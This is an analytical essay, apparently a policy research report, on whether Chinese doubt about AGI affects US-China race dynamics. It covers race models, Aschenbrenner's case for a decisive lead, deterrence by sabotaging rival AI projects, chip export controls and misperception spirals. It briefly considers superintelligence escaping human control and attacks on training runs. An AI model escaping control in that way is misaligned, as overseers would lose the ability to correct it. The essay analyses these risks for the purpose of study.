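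Two states can also behave differently without disagreeing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let each state either pause or race, and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In one of their four possible worlds, the leader pauses while the state behind races, although both consider a catastrophe equally bad. The leader has a good chance of winning even if it is careful, whereas its rival can catch up only by taking risks. An observer might wrongly conclude from their behaviour that the two states held different beliefs about AI.

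### What each side knows about the other

Armstrong and colleagues found that information can make a race more dangerous. In one case they modelled, two teams have the highest possible enmity, and the maximum capability is 2, twice the capability a team gives up by being completely safe. The risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. Teams that discover they are close in capability cut their precautions to get ahead.

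Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this result depends partly on assuming that the team with the highest score always wins. They add luck to the model and call a race "decisive" if a small lead in performance is likely to bring victory. This is a narrower meaning than in "decisive strategic advantage", because it concerns who gets the technology first, not what the technology can do to other states. On their scale, a performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and about 77 per cent when it is 6.

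In the plotted example, open information is more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness is above 6 and safer when it is below. Learning the gap between them makes states compete less if it is large and more if it is small. If luck matters a lot, even close rivals gain little from cutting corners, so openness does more good than harm. Publishing the results of AI tests could therefore calm a race if breakthroughs are unpredictable, but intensify it if the side that is slightly ahead is almost sure to win.

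Secrecy can also prevent a race from starting. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite South Africa, which worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971 and had six by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own. They also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's work can cause a disaster too, because each side then carries the full burden of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit. That may well apply to AI, since a laboratory in second place could also lose control of its models.

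Better information can put a competitor at a disadvantage. In *Startups and Upstarts*, Awaya and Krishna (2019) study an established firm and a startup that are trying to make an invention that may be impossible. The firms are equally good at research, but the established firm has better evidence about whether the invention can work. Awaya and Krishna show that, in one equilibrium, the startup wins at least as often as the established firm, and in many cases more often.

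Suppose the chance that the invention is possible starts at 50 per cent, and that research is worthwhile only above 22 per cent. The established firm's evidence is right 80 per cent of the time and the startup's 60 per cent. If the established firm gets bad news, it lowers its estimate to 20 per cent and quits, because it does not think it worthwhile to stay and learn from the startup. The startup sees it quit and infers that the news was bad. But if the startup's own evidence was good, its estimate is 27 per cent and it carries on alone.

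Each firm in the model still gains from improving its own evidence, so this does not mean that a firm should prefer ignorance. The startup's advantage disappears if the firms can't see each other quit. A government would often struggle to see whether a foreign laboratory had abandoned a line of secret research, so the result applies better to public announcements than to hidden programmes.

*Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai 2022) studies competitors who cannot see each other's findings or moves. Each must choose between acting early and waiting to make a better-informed decision. Waiting is risky even if research is free, because the rival may already have acted. In one equilibrium, fairly optimistic competitors do no research and choose at random between taking the risk and giving up. A government in a secret race could therefore act on poor evidence about AGI because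 it thinks there is no time to get better evidence.

Awaya and Krishna's firms and Bai's competitors start with the same beliefs and disagree only because they see different evidence. A rival that doubts AGI is near for this reason should treat a well-informed believer's spending as evidence that AGI is closer than it thought. The developers in Jensen and colleagues' model keep disagreeing even though they know each other's views. Washington and Beijing probably disagree in both ways. Seeing the unreleased models in American laboratories might lead Beijing to expect AGI sooner, but it would not settle the argument about nuclear deterrence, which is a matter of judgement.

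### What the models leave out

In most of these models, beliefs about the prize stay fixed, but a real government can change its mind suddenly, as the Trump administration did after Mythos. In the standard contest, a doubter that came to value the prize at 100 while the believer was still spending 16 would raise its own spending from 4 to 24. A real government could not increase its effort sixfold at once, especially if it was short of chips. How quickly a doubter could catch up after changing its mind may matter more than how much it doubted, but a contest in which everyone moves once can't model catching up. The players also can't sabotage each other or negotiate a limit.

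The models also treat each country as a single player. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices, which describes the United States poorly. If four competing American companies each value the prize at 100, they spend 75 in total. A Chinese doubter that values it at 25 drops out, and a Chinese believer that values it at 100 raises the total only to 80. If the companies are the competitors, Beijing's beliefs have little effect on how hard the Americans race. The companies may also want a different prize, since one can gain a great deal from beating another American company by six months even if the country gains nothing.

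Finally, people outside the race don't count in the players' calculations. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that when two players each count only their own losses from a catastrophe, each ignores half of their combined losses. About four-fifths of the world's people live in neither the United States nor China, so the share of the damage that both governments could ignore is far larger. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate during the race, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous models, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. But even a race that both governments were happy with could still leave everyone else much worse off.

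## Whether a rival's doubt invites a dash for a decisive lead

A government that thinks its rival doubts AGI may conclude that it should hurry. The rival is investing little in frontier AI and will be slow to respond, but one startling AI model could change its mind, so the chance may not last. A long lead could also let the government slow down later to make its AI safe. The plan could fail if the rival changed its mind partway through or attacked the project, and most models of AI races leave out both possibilities.

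### Aschenbrenner's case for a long lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series. He expected superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. His example of a technological lead was the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

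Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison is a poor guide to a war with China. Aschenbrenner argued separately that, against a nuclear power, better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

He didn't expect Chinese doubt to last. He compared China to Google, which looked far behind when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was competing hard a year and a half later. Once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", he wrote, it could build power stations and data centres faster than the United States and steal the algorithms from badly protected American laboratories. He advised Americans to plan for an all-out Chinese effort.

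A long lead would also leave time for safety work. Aschenbrenner thought that developers might have to delay by six months or so in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure they could control their AI. A country two years ahead could do this and still be 18 months ahead, but a country two months ahead would lose its lead. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and in return China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. Aschenbrenner considered an earlier treaty fanciful, because governments that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see how much a few months' lead mattered and would be tempted to cheat.

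One weakness of a dash is that it tends to end the rival's doubt that made it attractive. Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to take notice when AI began to automate programming, AI revenues soared and companies built trillion-dollar clusters. An American dash would produce all of these signs sooner.

A lead also improves safety only if the leader is willing to use the extra time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration wants AI dominance but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. If a laboratory gains eight months by skipping safety work and then needs eight months to do it properly, it has gained nothing. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, the outcome Aschenbrenner most fears from China.

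### When a rival would act against the project

A state that changes its mind late may be unable to catch up, but it could still try to wreck the leader's project. Let q be the probability it gives to the project being decisive, L what it would lose in that case, and C what it expects to lose by acting, including from retaliation. It gains by acting if q × L > C. If L is 100 and C is 20, the threshold is 20 per cent. A state that puts q at 5 per cent expects to lose 5 if it leaves the project alone, so it does nothing. If it later raises q to 30 per cent, it expects to lose 30, so it acts, even if the project has not changed.

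This assumes that the attack would work. If it stopped the project only half the time, the threshold would rise to 40 per cent and the state at 30 per cent would hold back. If hackers could reliably ruin a training run at a cost of 4, the threshold would fall and even the state at 5 per cent would gain by trying. A rival's doubt therefore protects a project much better against missile strikes than against hacking.

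War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses a 1995 paper by James Fearon to explain why states might fight anyway. They may have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. This lack of trust, called a commitment problem, is worst when power is about to shift. Robert Powell later stressed that the shift has to be large and fast compared with what the two sides would save by not fighting.

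Suppose that two states each expect to get half of something worth 100, and that each would lose 10 in a war. A state that expects its share to shrink from 50 to 45 will accept the loss, because fighting now would leave it with only 40. If it expects its rival's superintelligence to cut its share to 5, it will prefer to fight. The rival could promise to leave it 45, and both would be better off if the rival kept that promise, but nothing could force the rival to keep it once it had superintelligence. A doubter expects to end up with about 45 and a believer with about 5, so they may respond very differently to the same American project.

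Aschenbrenner assumes that China will accept a deal because it knows it can't win, but the United States would be promising not to interfere just as it was about to become able to break that promise with few consequences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider preventive war particularly plausible when a state cannot credibly commit itself not to use AGI for domination. Aschenbrenner meant the offer partly to prevent last-ditch sabotage, but it might come too late if the United States made it when its victory was already clear.

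Governments may be slower to attack than the formula implies. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but never did so. Rendall and colleagues think leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, though they think this could change if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. In a war game cited in *The Manhattan Trap*, the states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But the game was about a race to extremely powerful AI, so it is weaker evidence of how states would behave if they doubted such AI was near or decisive.

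### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each country would expect the other to disable any project aimed at a monopoly on superintelligence, so neither would try for one. The attacker could start with spying and covert damage to a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally to missiles. Burying a data centre would offer little protection because insiders and hackers could still sabotage it, and construction would take three to five times as long.

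Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that this standoff already exists by default. A state can expect to lose its project, they write, "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk." A doubter doesn't believe the project poses such a risk. If Beijing put q at 5 per cent, it would have no reason to carry out a difficult and risky attack, and if Washington knew this, it would have little to fear beyond easy hacking.

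Deterrence depends on what Washington thinks Beijing believes about AGI. If Washington wrongly thinks Beijing expects AGI to be near and decisive, it may still hold back for fear of an attack, even though the threat isn't real. The opposite mistake may lead Washington to press on until Beijing attacks. Washington could make this second mistake even if its estimate of Chinese beliefs was correct a year earlier, because Beijing may have suddenly changed its mind since then.

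A doubting state that changes its mind late also has little time to make its threats clear. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want each side to know in advance what the other would do at each stage and that it is ready to do it. A state has little reason to prepare such responses while it doubts. Miles Brundage, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that Cold War deterrence became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and contact between the two militaries, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state that thought its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless might feel it had to strike at once, even with incomplete information.

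Suppose an American project needs four years and China becomes convinced after three that AGI is near and decisive. If China needs two years to build its own system, it has already lost the race, but it can still stop the Americans if it needs only three months to prepare an attack. A state that doubts loses its chance to compete well before it loses its chance to sabotage, so a country that relies on its rival's doubt needs that doubt to last almost until the project is finished.

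Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that a sabotage standoff is stable only if states can see each other's projects clearly and disrupt them. Security would have to stop terrorists but not rival governments. Aschenbrenner wants American laboratories to keep the Chinese government out too. If they succeeded, a newly convinced China might know that a dash was under way but not how close it was to success, and might well attack a project still years from producing anything decisive.

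### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and states know this, then an American project would look to China like a threat to its survival. They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war: China might not have "woken up", the Americans might hide their progress, or China might think it could win. They doubt anyone could hide such a large project. And if the race were close enough for China to think it could win, the Americans would have no time to spare for safety.

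They also see a dilemma over spying. If Chinese spies can get into the project, China can copy the work and keep up, but keeping them out gives China more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if China has not woken up to AGI, the United States has no reason to race either, because it would be racing only to avoid being beaten. This applies to a China that doubts AGI is near or decisive, and it is convincing if the doubt is permanent. But an American government might race today because it expects China to start in two years. The case for racing that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out allows for this, since it assumes that another country is racing or is likely to do so in future. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states mainly want security, whereas a government that wanted to dominate others would welcome an unsuspecting rival.

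One of their examples shows why it matters whether China's doubt will last. The United States thinks that a superintelligence it builds has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad, so it goes ahead. If China were certain to remain doubtful and had only a 5 per cent chance of building a superintelligence, holding back would be safer. But if China has a 50 per cent chance of changing its mind, and then a 40 per cent chance of building one, the risk of waiting is again 20 per cent and the United States goes ahead. The example leaves out the risk of an attack on the American project. If the dash added 15 percentage points of risk from an equally bad war, its total risk would be 25 per cent, and holding back would be better.

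The United States can thus fall into the trap after it has started its project, if China changes its mind late. While China doubts that AGI is near and decisive, the project seems safe from attack. If China then becomes convinced, it will see the half-built project as a threat to its survival, and the two countries will have had no reason to set up inspections or build trust. Washington could stop at that point, but it would have to persuade Beijing that it had.

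### Whether a decisive lead is possible

Both the dash and the attack make much less sense if no lead in AI would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman argue that, for a lead to be decisive, superintelligence would have to defeat nuclear deterrence and also increase military power suddenly, because rivals would see a gradual increase coming and could catch up or intervene. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could make a disarming strike reliable.

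Fearon uses North Korea to show how little other kinds of superiority matter against nuclear weapons. It has 7 per cent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and Washington has not been able to make it give them up. Fearon argues that even if AGI made a country enormously rich, it still couldn't safely invade a nuclear power. He compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The weaker side can therefore win a nuclear crisis if it cares more about the outcome.

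Nuclear powers could also change how they deliver their weapons. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly in response to American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Qinghai. New weapons also take time to deploy. A superintelligence might design a brilliant drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories and work out how to use the swarm. Fearon concludes that a decisive advantage is too unlikely to justify intensive racing or a preemptive attack. Sheehan, the Carnegie scholar, also told Thompson that he doubts such an advantage would follow.

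This reply works better against a deliberate disarming strike than against other uses of superintelligence. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, although he doesn't think it likely. But a government planning a dash needs more than the possibility of something unforeseen, because it would eventually have to risk its cities on a strike it had never been able to test.

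Fearon also accepts that small improvements in the ability to strike first could start a new nuclear build-up and make a crisis more dangerous. His argument reduces the risk of preventive action only if the state that is behind in AI accepts it. If Washington agreed with him but Beijing did not, American companies might keep working towards superintelligence for commercial reasons while Beijing prepared to stop what it saw as a bid to dominate the world.

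### Chip export controls as a bet on timelines

American limits on selling advanced chips to China are the clearest real policy that depends on a bet about when AGI will arrive. They leave Chinese developers short of computing power now, but they may encourage China to build a chip industry that no longer needs American suppliers.

Suppose that without controls China would always have half as much computing power as the United States. With controls, it starts at 10 per cent of the American level, but the figure rises by 10 percentage points a year as Chinese chipmakers grow, shielded from foreign competition. The controls then leave China worse off for four years and better off afterwards. China would have 30 per cent if AGI arrived after two years and 90 per cent if it arrived after eight, compared with 50 per cent without controls.

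The numbers are invented, and the biggest uncertainty is whether controls speed up the growth of China's chip industry. Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 suggest that it would pursue self-sufficiency even if it could buy freely. If so, the controls hurt Washington less in the long run than the example implies. If Schneider is right that China's shortage will last another five years, the controls are most useful to someone who expects AGI within that time.

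Aschenbrenner called the controls "incredibly prescient" in 2024 but did not expect them to keep China out of the race. He estimated that Chinese AI chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, and thought China could afford even much more expensive ones. He seems to have underestimated how hard it would be for China to make enough of them. More than two years later, Chinese laboratories are delaying models because they lack computing power.

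While China doubts AGI, chip controls serve as insurance against it changing its mind. A China that mainly wants AI for factories and shopping recommendations loses little by not having the largest clusters. If it came to believe in AGI, it would suddenly need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and new chip factories take years to build. The controls would matter most then, although they might also help to change China's mind.

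The controls that provide this insurance also make an attack more likely. In Katzke and Futerman's analysis, a state that thinks it can win the race has less reason to use force against the leader. If China comes to believe that AGI is near and decisive after controls have left it no chance of catching up, it can only negotiate, accept defeat or sabotage the American project. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be an obvious place for such a conflict to start.

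Controls could also make later agreements harder to enforce. Brundage wants to monitor AI development by tracking chips, and to make access to the newest ones conditional on following safety rules. A separate Chinese supply chain would complicate tracking and leave Washington with less to offer.

Washington has repeatedly loosened the controls since Aschenbrenner wrote, and now allows H200 sales to China under certain conditions. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach counts the looser controls among the ways events have departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. Rendall and colleagues see the loosening as a sign that the government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. A government counting on Chinese doubt to win a decisive lead would be unlikely to let China buy the chips that China would need if it changed its mind. The sales make more sense if officials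 think AGI is distant, expect little from a lead in it, or want Nvidia to make money.

Chip sales are also hard to undo. Washington can stop new shipments, but it can't take back chips already in Chinese data centres, and a company that bought them to run a shopping app could use them to train a frontier model instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends chips that can detect when someone has moved them without permission and disable themselves. Brundage suggests remote off-switches for buyers that break agreed safety rules. Such features might let Washington sell chips to China while Beijing doubts that AGI is near or decisive, and still be protected if Beijing changed its mind. They would work only if Chinese engineers could not remove them and Beijing was willing to buy the chips. The more seriously Beijing took AGI, the less it would want to depend on hardware that Washington could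 switch off.

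## How mistaken beliefs about the rival feed on themselves

A government that restricts its rival's access to chips also changes the evidence it uses to judge that rival. If China responds to American restrictions by gathering its chips into one huge cluster, Washington may conclude that Beijing is determined to reach AGI first, even though Beijing was mostly reacting to the restrictions. Washington would then be basing its policy on a belief that its own restrictions had helped create.

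### The spiral

The political scientist Robert Jervis called this pattern a spiral in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). A state that arms to protect itself knows it means no harm and tends to assume its rival knows this too. When the rival arms in response, the state sees no innocent reason for it and decides that the rival must be ambitious. It then arms further, and the rival reasons in the same way.

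Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing is a believer, and Beijing then builds a large training cluster with Chinese-made chips. A believer would do this 80 per cent of the time. A doubter would do it 10 per cent of the time without export controls, but 40 per cent of the time under them, because it would fear being cut off completely. Out of 1,000 governments in Beijing's position, 300 would be believers, and 240 of those would build the cluster. Of the 700 doubters, 280 would build it under export controls and 70 without them. If Washington forgets the effect of its own controls, it compares 240 with 70 and becomes 77 per cent sure that Beijing is a believer. It should compare 240 with 280, which gives 46 per cent.

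The gap widens if Washington acts on its conclusion by tightening the controls and Beijing then puts its best laboratories under military secrecy. A Beijing that believes in AGI would do this 80 per cent of the time. One that doubts it would do so 10 per cent of the time if left alone and 60 per cent under the tighter controls. A Washington that ignores the effect of its controls is now 96 per cent sure that Beijing believes in AGI, while one that accounts for it is only 53 per cent sure. If the two steps are independent, a Beijing that doubted AGI all along would take both 24 per cent of the time under this pressure, but only 1 per cent of the time if left alone.

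Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American technology controls and China's response as a "snowball effect", and predicts that a cornered China will look for leverage, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo warns that the aggressive American approach could trigger a conflict. But two governments can escalate without misunderstanding each other. Biden's officials said privately that the controls were meant to keep China from getting ahead, so Beijing is right to see them as hostile. It could still be wrong about how far Washington means to go, because a government that wants to keep a military edge might impose the same restrictions as one that wants permanent control over China.

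Jervis also described the opposite danger, that restraint may look like weakness to a rival that really is ambitious and so encourage it. The careful Washington should therefore not dismiss the cluster. Its estimate still rises from 30 to 46 per cent, because believers build such clusters twice as often as doubters do, even under pressure.

### How belief in AGI could spread

In a spiral, Beijing can doubt AGI throughout, while only Washington's opinion of Beijing changes. But American behaviour could also change what Beijing thinks of AGI. Chinese officials might reason that the Americans would not be spending $800 billion a year on data centres unless they knew something. If this persuaded Beijing to race, Washington's original fear would come true.

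A government's spending on AI is poor evidence about AGI if fear of its rival caused the spending. Suppose each government puts the chance that AGI is near and decisive at 10 per cent, and doubles the odds whenever the other makes a large new commitment. After three such commitments by each side, both put the chance at 47 per cent, though they have only seen each other's reactions and have learned nothing new about AI.

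What companies say is even weaker evidence, because they have investors to impress. A working model is much harder to fake. If belief spreads mainly through rhetoric, governments could slow it by speaking more carefully, but that won't help much if it spreads through what models can do. The events of the past decade offer a rough test of which is true.

AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie in May 2017. Two months later, China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Many commentators have called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", although officials must have begun work on such a broad plan before Ke Jie lost. AlphaGo may have persuaded Beijing that AI mattered, but the government's priorities in the following years were narrow uses such as surveillance and factory automation rather than AGI.

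According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), American fears of losing an AI race to China began with the Chinese plan. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Washington imposed its broad chip controls in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have caused them.

ChatGPT changed official language in China, where the Politburo first mentioned 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence") five months after its release, but it seems to have had less effect on beliefs. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in the magazine The Wire China in September 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers were still not convinced that AGI was imminent. These advisers saw current AI as a promising step toward AGI, but probably not enough to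 reach it.

DeepSeek's success had opposite effects in the two capitals. Its R1 model came out on the day Trump took office in January 2025, and David Sacks soon cited it as proof that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's order on AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that strong models from DeepSeek and Zhipu led the Chinese government to push harder for the adoption of AI. DeepSeek's success also showed that a country with fewer chips could nearly catch up. That is a reason to doubt that a short lead would be decisive, even though a demonstration by China's own laboratories might have been expected to make its leaders believe in AGI.

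The events of 2026 better fit the idea that belief spreads. Anthropic's Mythos appeared in April, and Amodei called for a slowdown in September. That same month, Chinese researchers published their plan for self-improving AI, and the government's new safety framework listed loss of control as a risk. In November, *Qiushi* warned of an intelligence explosion. The timing doesn't prove that the Americans caused these Chinese developments. The Five-Year Plan had promised to explore paths to AGI before Mythos existed, and Chinese officials may have been reacting to Chinese models. The framework and the *Qiushi* warning also concern the dangers of advanced AI, so Beijing may be coming to share the American laboratories' fears but not Washington's hopes of victory.

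Washington's record suggests that governments are persuaded more by what AI systems can do than by what people say about them. Trump dismissed Amodei's warnings, but his administration changed its policy after Mythos. This is only one case, though, and officials were alarmed by Mythos's hacking ability rather than by progress toward AGI.

American rhetoric may still feed the spiral, even if it convinces nobody to believe in AGI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when Washington released its AI Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said at one meeting that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. An official who reads such a line learns much more about what Washington seems to want than about when AGI will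 arrive.

### Ó hÉigeartaigh's case against the race story

Rendall and colleagues quote the conclusion of Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge professor, that the story of China racing for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that the real race to AGI is among American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to justify building their own.

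In an early example from 2017, Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

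Companies that sell to the armed forces have gained too. The heads of Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both companies won large defence contracts. Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying with past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. Like Transformer, they acknowledge that some of the people warning about China believe what they say.

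Commercial interest explains the popularity of the story of US-China competition over AI better than it explains Washington's actions. Anthropic uses the story to argue for strict chip controls, while Nvidia uses it to argue that America wins by selling its technology to everyone. Since the same story supports both policies, it can't explain why Washington would choose one over the other. Companies may not be the story's main source either. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) finds that talk of an AI cold war comes mainly from officials and policy commentators treating AI as a matter of national security.

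*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as finding it plausible that AI could one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he objects to the claim that China is already racing for that advantage, and he fears that the claim could become self-fulfilling.

The main reply is that Chinese laboratories and scientists had AGI goals of their own. Qian objects to treating DeepSeek as the only Chinese laboratory that cares about AGI, and traces ideas from scientists to the government. In 2024 Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, described combining generalist and specialist models as a path to AGI, and the 2026 Five-Year Plan pairs the same two kinds of model. In 2025 Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University spoke of swarms of AI agents that would produce collective intelligence, and the plan also lists swarm intelligence. These resemblances do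 not prove that the scientists influenced the plan, because officials could have wanted both technologies for ordinary industrial reasons.

Qian's evidence and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument are compatible. A laboratory can want to build AGI without its government wanting to dominate the world, and Qian agrees that Beijing is not yet convinced. But her evidence weakens the hope that Beijing would stay unconvinced if Americans stopped talking about a race, because scientists with access to the Politburo could persuade it themselves.

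### Why a late convert may be the most dangerous racer

Dean Ball was the main staff writer of the AI Action Plan during five months at the White House. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said "thank god" that China did not seem very "AGI-pilled". He worried that this could change late, because he thought latecomers were at a greater disadvantage. If China suddenly took AGI seriously and found itself far behind, he thought the outcomes could be very dangerous.

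A state that starts late has fewer safe ways to catch up. It can't quickly get the chips and engineers its rival spent years collecting, but within months it can cut safety tests, steal models or sabotage the other side. It also has less practice controlling powerful AI. Its officials may have just concluded that losing would be a catastrophe, as Soviet leaders did after Hiroshima, so they may accept risks they would have refused a year earlier.

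Ball also criticised Americans who say that winning the AI race would secure permanent American hegemony. He doubted this claim and thought it made other countries distrust the United States. If Chinese leaders came to believe in AGI after years of hearing such claims, they would already have a frightening account of what losing would mean.

An experiment seems at first to support Ball's worry. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play companies developing a technology, and analysed 338 people from 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared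 with 1 and 0.6 for Safe development. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one.

The player in front at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. But winners and tied players could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

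Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices. The findings about race position come from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it wasn't significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, each step behind slightly lowered the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again.

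The game's rules also protect a losing player from the consequences of taking risks. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans Are More Diverse* that a player who finishes behind never faces the setback and keeps all earlier earnings. A state that lost control of its AI while in second place would have no such protection. When Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game, the effect of falling behind differed from model to model.

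Every player also knew the prize from the start, so nobody came to believe in it late, and the experiment is therefore only weak evidence for Ball's argument. A more robust result was that players copied each other. In a level race, a player who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This too is a correlation, and players could see each other's moves perfectly. But it suggests that recklessness can spread even between players who understand each other, so better information alone might not stop a race.

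### Poor information in race games

Role-playing games let players hide things from each other, as governments do. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies competing to build AI that would transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

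Players with only public information often had a limited or mistaken picture of events. Deception was common even when teams had agreed to slow down, and so was theft of models and algorithms. Companies often stressed safety to governments but neglected it internally, so a government could be wrong about its own country's laboratories as well as its rival's. Races often ended with two national blocs, and the losing side used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI.

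These are the impressions of facilitators who helped design the game and had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Many players already worked on AI or were training to do so, and those at the conference sessions belonged to a community that worries about AI risk. Some findings also follow from the game's rules. Governments were always catching up with the effects of the last generation of AI, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues had designed the game so that companies would pull ahead unless governments acted early. The deception is more informative because players chose it themselves. The three facilitators' account can't establish how common deception would be among real governments, but it shows how easily a promise to slow down can fail to reassure anyone.

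### Complacency about a quiet racer

A government that worries too much about spirals can make the opposite mistake of explaining everything its rival does as a reaction to its own policies, and may miss the moment when the rival really starts to race. Suppose Beijing takes three independent steps, each twice as likely from a believer as from a doubter under pressure. If a careful Washington starts with a 30 per cent probability that Beijing is a believer, it moves to 46, then 63, then 77 per cent. A Washington that dismisses each step as a natural response to export controls stays at 30. The careful Washington needs three signs to become as confident as the forgetful one was after a single cluster of signs, but its confidence is then well founded.

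Qian thinks many Americans have shared Ball's relief, believing that Chinese doubt was giving the United States time to extend its lead or giving safety research time to catch up. They could stay relieved after the doubt has ended, because Chinese laboratories have worked on self-improving AI under other names. A Chinese race might also look different from an American one. If Beijing decided to race for AGI through robots, the first signs might appear in factories and training centres, and an analyst counting data centres could miss them.

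Beijing could be complacent about Washington too. If American companies have used AGI as a sales pitch since 2017, Chinese analysts have good reason to discount what they hear from Silicon Valley. They might keep doing so even after the predictions become accurate. Exaggeration can therefore make American intentions look more threatening and real warnings about AI less believable.

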